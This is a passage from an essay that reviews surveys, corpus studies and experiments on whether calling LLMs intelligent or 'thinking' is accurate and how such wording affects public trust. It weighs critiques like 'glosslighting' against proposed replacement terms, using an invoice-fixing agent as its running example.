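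The respondents also chose which of ten criteria mattered to their own use of "intelligence" and which ones they thought LLMs lacked. The table lists five of the ten.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Agreement on the top three was surprisingly broad for a word that supposedly has no shared meaning, and hardly varied by field or seniority. Much of the remaining disagreement could therefore be about whether LLMs generalize, adapt and reason, which researchers can test. But those words need defining too, and Højer and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have understood them differently.

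The bottom row shows that the last column needs to be read with caution. ChatGPT obviously has no body, yet 47 percent of respondents didn't mark embodiment as lacking, so leaving a box empty evidently didn't mean that someone thought LLMs had the ability. This weakens Højer and colleagues' comparison with the 2022 survey. Only about a third of their respondents marked understanding as lacking, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change from the earlier even split, but some of the other two-thirds may just have skipped the box. The 2022 statement was also about what some model could do in principle, not about models that existed.

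About 56 percent of students called LLMs intelligent, compared with 48 percent of postdocs and 23 percent of senior researchers. People who were trying to build intelligent technology were also more likely to think it already existed. When respondents picked intelligent things from a list, LLM-based systems ranked between ants and amoebas, and agentic systems ranked slightly below non-agentic ones. This is odd if acting on the world and learning from feedback count toward intelligence, but agents in 2024 were much less capable than they are now. The whole survey is dated for the same reason, so although it is good evidence of opinion in early 2025, a repeat might produce quite different results.

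### What the public says

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Thirty-three percent said better, 29 percent said worse and 25 percent said about the same. The gap between "better" and "worse" is too small to mean much, since the poll's margin of error was about 4 points.

All three answers presuppose that AI thinks. Someone who believes that it doesn't could have chosen "worse", so the poll doesn't measure how many Americans believe that it does. It is more informative about what they believe AI is good at. On factual questions, 44 percent said AI was better than people and 18 percent said it was worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33 and 28 percent, and for creativity 25 and 37 percent. People who used AI a lot rated it higher in all three areas.

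Some of the other answers were mainly about people, because saying that AI "thinks better" than someone is an insult, even if "thinks" alone may not be praise. Fifty-two percent said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51 percent said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to say that AI is smarter than members of the other party than to say it is smarter than members of their own.

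Turing's forecast was about "the use of words and general educated opinion". The use of words has changed much as he expected, though about 25 years late. A pollster can ask whether AI thinks better than a college professor, and most people will answer. OpenAI can tell customers that its o1 models "think before they answer", a phrase that Højer and colleagues quote. Educated opinion had moved less by early 2025, when about seven in ten researchers could be expected to object to the claim that LLMs are intelligent. The comparison is rough, because "intelligent" and "thinks" are different words and researchers are a small part of the educated public, but it suggests that people can say AI "thinks" while rejecting the claim that it does.

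### Counting mental words in news and research

Linguists can study usage without polls by counting what people write unprompted. For *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of online news for sentences in which "AI" or "ChatGPT" was the subject of a mental verb, such as "knows" or "thinks". They found fewer than they expected. The most common verb was "needs" for "AI", with 661 occurrences, and "knows" for "ChatGPT", with 32. Many uses of "needs", as in "AI needs more data", did not attribute a mind to AI, just as "the car needs oil" does not attribute one to a car.

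A list of verbs misses other ways of making a system sound human. In *AnthroScore* (2024), Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford hid the name of the system in each sentence and had a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

log (probability of a human pronoun, such as "she" ÷ probability of a nonhuman pronoun, such as "it")

A score of zero means both kinds fit equally well, and a positive score means the sentence reads more like one about a person. The average score of research papers rose steadily over 15 years, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they were about. Freire and colleagues report that a later analysis by Lujain Ibrahim and Cheng also found human-like sentences becoming more common in abstracts about LLMs.

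The score can rise without writers making more mistakes, because accurate sentences about systems will sound more human as the systems do more of the work that people do. "It ran the tests, found the fault and repaired it" could describe a programmer, but all of it is true of the invoice agent.

### Whether the wording changes how people treat a system

Critics often worry that mental words make people trust machines too much. Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, randomly assigning each person to see versions with or without human-like wording. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. The kind of product and the kind of human-like wording seemed to matter more than whether such wording was present.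 The null result is more convincing because Bender is one of the best-known critics of such language. It doesn't rule out a small effect, since an experiment with 477 people in each group and one answer from each would usually detect a difference of about nine percentage points but could easily miss one of three.

Other experiments have found effects of wording, though not always where critics would expect them. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described decision-making software to 397 people in one study and 622 in another, variously calling it an algorithm, a computer program, artificial intelligence or something else. The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people use a simulated LLM that referred to itself either as "I" or as "the system". Using "I" made the information seem more accurate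 and less risky in only one of the contexts they tested. Giving the system a voice made the information seem more accurate overall.

People's beliefs about a system's competence probably affect whether they take its advice more than their beliefs about its feelings do. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming had 410 people rate ChatGPT's mental capacities and then decide whether to take its advice. People who credited it with more knowledge, memory and reasoning took more of its advice. Those who credited it with emotions took slightly less, and belief in its consciousness had no positive association with taking advice. These are correlations, so people who had already found ChatGPT reliable may have both rated it as more intelligent and followed its advice. But if the pattern is causal, telling a manager "the agent knows the billing code" is riskier than saying "the agent was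 happy to help", because the manager might act on the first statement.

Wording can also affect whom people blame. In an experiment by Petersen and Almor, cited by Freire and colleagues, describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. If the invoice agent sends a customer the wrong bill, the company has a reason to say "the agent made a mistake" rather than "our software made a mistake".

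People can rely too much on a system whatever it is called. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting an AI assistant. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when its advice was right, and about 15 points lower when its advice was wrong. Consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't vary how the assistant was described, so their results don't show whether a plainer description would have made people check its advice more carefully.

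### The charge of double meaning

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) accuse companies and researchers of profiting from polysemy, the normal tendency of words to have several related senses. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when a speaker benefits from one sense and can fall back on another if someone objects. For example, an investor might read that a model reasons and picture a mind at work. If a critic objects, the company can reply that "reasoning" is just the technical name for the text the model writes before its answer. The paper's term for this is "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

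On this account, glosslighting doesn't require an intent to deceive. A scientist who sincerely means only the narrow sense of a word can still be glosslighting if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and the scientist's institution rewards the wording.

LaCroix and colleagues begin their history of "thinking" and "reasoning" with Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper on chain of thought. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but their title says, without the inner quotation marks, that the method "elicits reasoning". Technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 then presented chain of thought as a source of better "reasoning capabilities". LaCroix and colleagues regard these improvements as only better benchmark scores. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a setting named "enable_thinking", which makes the model write more before it answers. LaCroix and colleagues conclude that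 companies present wordy intermediate text as evidence of a mental process while remaining free to say that it is only text.

LaCroix and colleagues give a fair account of how a caveat disappeared between a research paper and a settings menu. Their definition also requires a retreat to the narrow meaning of "thinking", and their evidence for that is weaker. Wei and colleagues stated their caveat before anyone had challenged them. LaCroix and colleagues show that a company could retreat in this way, but they don't describe one doing so. They also say that non-experts are virtually guaranteed to be misled, but Inie's null result suggests that human-like wording doesn't reliably change how much people trust a product. OpenAI's phrase "think before they answer" is a better example for them than Wei's title, because OpenAI was selling the models and few customers would have known the technical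 sense.

Complaints about describing programs with mental words are much older than LLMs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He advised programmers to use a meaningless name such as G0034 instead, then see whether they could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

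McDermott's advice is easy to try on a chain of thought. Engineers who knew the intermediate text only as G0034 would find that its content affects the final answer on some tasks. They would soon want a better name, and "reasoning" would be an obvious choice. But they would also find that G0034 sometimes describes a calculation the network didn't do, which they might not have thought to check if they had called it "reasoning" from the start.

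### In defense of borrowed words

LaCroix and colleagues accept that borrowing everyday words is normal in science. The founders of reinforcement learning, for example, took ideas like reward from psychology, and the resulting algorithms later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine cells do. But LaCroix and colleagues argue that the audience has changed. Experts who shared background assumptions once did most of the talking, and now investors, voters and customers hear the same words. They compare this to Darwin's "fitness", a technical term that did great harm when people applied its everyday meaning to society.

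*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a guide for researchers who talk to journalists, shows how a borrowed word can become a standard technical term. "Learn", in "machine learning", goes back to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel about programs that played checkers. "Read" and "predict" have been ordinary terms in NLP for decades, and most researchers no longer associate them with minds. "Predict" once described what prophets did, so the colleague who insists that the invoice agent is only predicting text is also using a borrowed word.

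Wilson advises researchers to say what they mean by a word like "reason", and to use a plainer word if one will do. But he wants them to tolerate shorthand, since people describe even lamps and umbrellas in human terms. When a journalist says a model thinks, the researcher can point out the shorthand, agree that it is natural and explain what the model can't do.

Avoiding mental words can also mislead people. LaCroix and colleagues accurately describe an "agentic" system as a model called in a loop, and write that most of what is new is the label. But such a loop rarely finished a long software task with the weaker models of 2023, and it often does with current models. Someone who knew only that agents were loops would have had no reason to expect any difference.

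Phrases that downplay LLMs can also have two meanings. "It only predicts the next word" is true in the technical sense, at least of the basic training, but it makes most people think of the suggestions on a phone keyboard. A skeptic can use the phrase to imply that an agent couldn't repair a billing system. If the agent then repairs one, the skeptic can claim to have meant only the technical sense, which nobody had denied. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Some people infer a mind from fluent text, and others treat next-token prediction as proof that a system has no access to meaning. The paper recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably and what kinds of agency people are implicitly attributing to it.

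### What the proposed new names would tell a reader

Some critics want to replace the words. A 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics*, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites, recommended editing papers about AI to remove language that makes it sound human. Whether that helps depends on the replacement. A good one should let someone who has never seen the invoice agent predict at least as much about it as they could from the old word, with fewer wrong guesses.

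Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field's name has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She describes it as a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and his coauthors needed a label for a grant proposal that covered loosely related problems, and they wanted to distance themselves from the rival field of cybernetics. People now apply the term to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces and generate text. In her view, the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn to do anything, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes.

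Bender is right that a buyer learns very little from the term "AI". A product that "uses AI" might be a spam filter or an agent that can delete files. People also think of different things when they hear the term. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. But Bender's claim about separate systems fits protein folding and face matching much better than it fits LLMs. OpenAI's GDPval study gave the same models work from 44 occupations. The invoice agent does not have one narrow purpose either, since it could also draft the apology to the customers in California.

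"Probabilistic automation", the alternative to "AI" in Inie's title, has the advantage of indicating that the agent may handle the same bug differently on two occasions, so the manager shouldn't rely on one success. But the term could also describe a slot machine, and it doesn't indicate that the agent will read an error message and try something else.

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare the models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. Gopnik also doubts that intelligence is a single ability, so she would lose little by dropping the word.

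This description leads to some good predictions. An agent that draws on what people have written should do well on a common kind of bug that programmers have discussed online for years, and worse on a rule that only the company's accountant knows. The description also raises questions that "thinks" leaves out, such as who wrote the material and whether anyone will keep writing it. But a library doesn't edit files, and no library contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. Freire and colleagues mention a similar objection by Lederman, that LLMs can produce new combinations and don't just pass information on. Farrell and his coauthors can answer that markets and bureaucracies also transform information. A bureaucracy is a fairly good comparison for an agent, since it follows procedures, keeps files and acts on people's behalf. But if a manager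 wants to know what the agent will do after a failed test, "it will look for another cause" is a better answer than any theory of institutions can give.

According to Freire and colleagues, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues suggest the term "intermediate computations" for the text labeled "thinking". The term discourages people from imagining a mind deliberating, but it also implies that the text is the computation that produced the answer. "Intermediate text" would avoid that implication, which experiments on chain of thought have shown to be unreliable.

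Freire and colleagues also propose replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The second wording is safer but supports far fewer predictions. If the engineer says that the agent knows the company stores its times in London time, her colleague can expect it to get this right when someone rewords the question, and to use the fact when it edits the code. He can't expect either if she says only that its output contained the fact. Both expectations are easy to test, and if the agent meets them, the second wording leaves out something true and useful.

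Their term "agentic tool" is more useful. They use it for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, while people still set its goals and limits. A manager who hears that the invoice agent is an agentic tool can expect it to choose its own steps, stop when the task is done and need limits on which files it may change. "Tool" also suggests, correctly, that the company is responsible for a wrong invoice. The manager would still have to ask whether the agent will remember the time-zone bug next week.
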